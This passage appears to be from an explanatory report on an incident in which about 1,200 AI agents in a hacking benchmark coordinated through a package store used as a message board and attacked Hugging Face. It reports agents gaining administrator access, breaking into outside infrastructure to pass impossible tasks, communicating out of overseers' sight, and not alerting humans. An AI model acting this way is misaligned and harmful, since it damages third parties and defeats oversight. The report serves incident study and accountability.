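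At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once for unknown reasons. All 11 agents identified as the attack's most important coordinators had exited by then or soon after, and activity fell sharply. This was close to a natural experiment of the coordinators' effect. But many ordinary participants stopped too, and the attack had produced little useful information about the scorer, so we can't tell how much of the drop was due to the loss of the coordinators.

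The investigators could not run the obvious next test, a counterfactual replay with the coordinator's messages removed from the board, because they could not query the research model that about 95% of the agents ran on. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol was available but would have been a poor substitute, and the replay would also have needed hundreds of other agents using a copy of the board.

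OpenAI did run a broader counterfactual test. In preliminary experiments on ExploitGym, a model's tendency to break into outside infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. This is evidence that the test conditions mattered a great deal, but it doesn't help divide responsibility among the agents, because they all worked under similar conditions.

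OpenAI's figures also suggest that the tasks contributed to the attack. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the benchmark's 898 tasks but 93% of those discussed on the board. An impossible task gave an agent a reason to look for another way to pass, but it didn't force the agent to attack anyone. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human and none that tried, which matters when assigning fault.

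### The dispute over access

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had said in advance that investigators of such an incident would need, among other things, to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. The investigators got nearly complete transcripts for the main period and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model, and the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

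They spent six days at OpenAI, which limited them to seven agreed questions and could redact any non-public information. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They acknowledge that wanting AI companies to stay willing to share such records affected some of their judgement calls.

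Critics objected that an investigation isn't independent if the company under investigation chooses the questions, supplies the evidence and can edit the result. But OpenAI invited the investigators back twice after they complained of gaps, and their transcripts went from covering roughly 30% of the board's activity to a little over 90%. The objection about missing evidence is therefore much weaker for the week of the attack.

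OpenAI says that the agents behind the July board ran on a model that had trained during an earlier period when agents had an improvised message board and internet access. Training runs in May and June may therefore partly explain the first message on 8 July. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before 6 July, so their graph covers little of what happened before then.

### OpenAI's decisions and California's lawsuit

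Several human decisions are more plausible but-for causes of the attack than any single agent's action. On 27 June, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package store as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the store had failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, closed the routes it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. If it had not resumed them, the agents that attacked Hugging Face would not have been running.

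Whether OpenAI was at fault depends on what it knew, or should have known, on 7 July. The June alert was in the company's records by then, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the board existed or how much the communication between agents mattered. The same question arises for the Committer that merged a patch before bad news arrived, except that some of OpenAI's staff already had the news.

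California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging, according to the Los Angeles Times, that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Proving that claim doesn't require identifying which of the 1,200 agents caused the attack. The more relevant evidence is who at OpenAI received which warnings in June and early July, and what they did about them. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, so their reconstruction of the agents' messages provides only a small part of that evidence.
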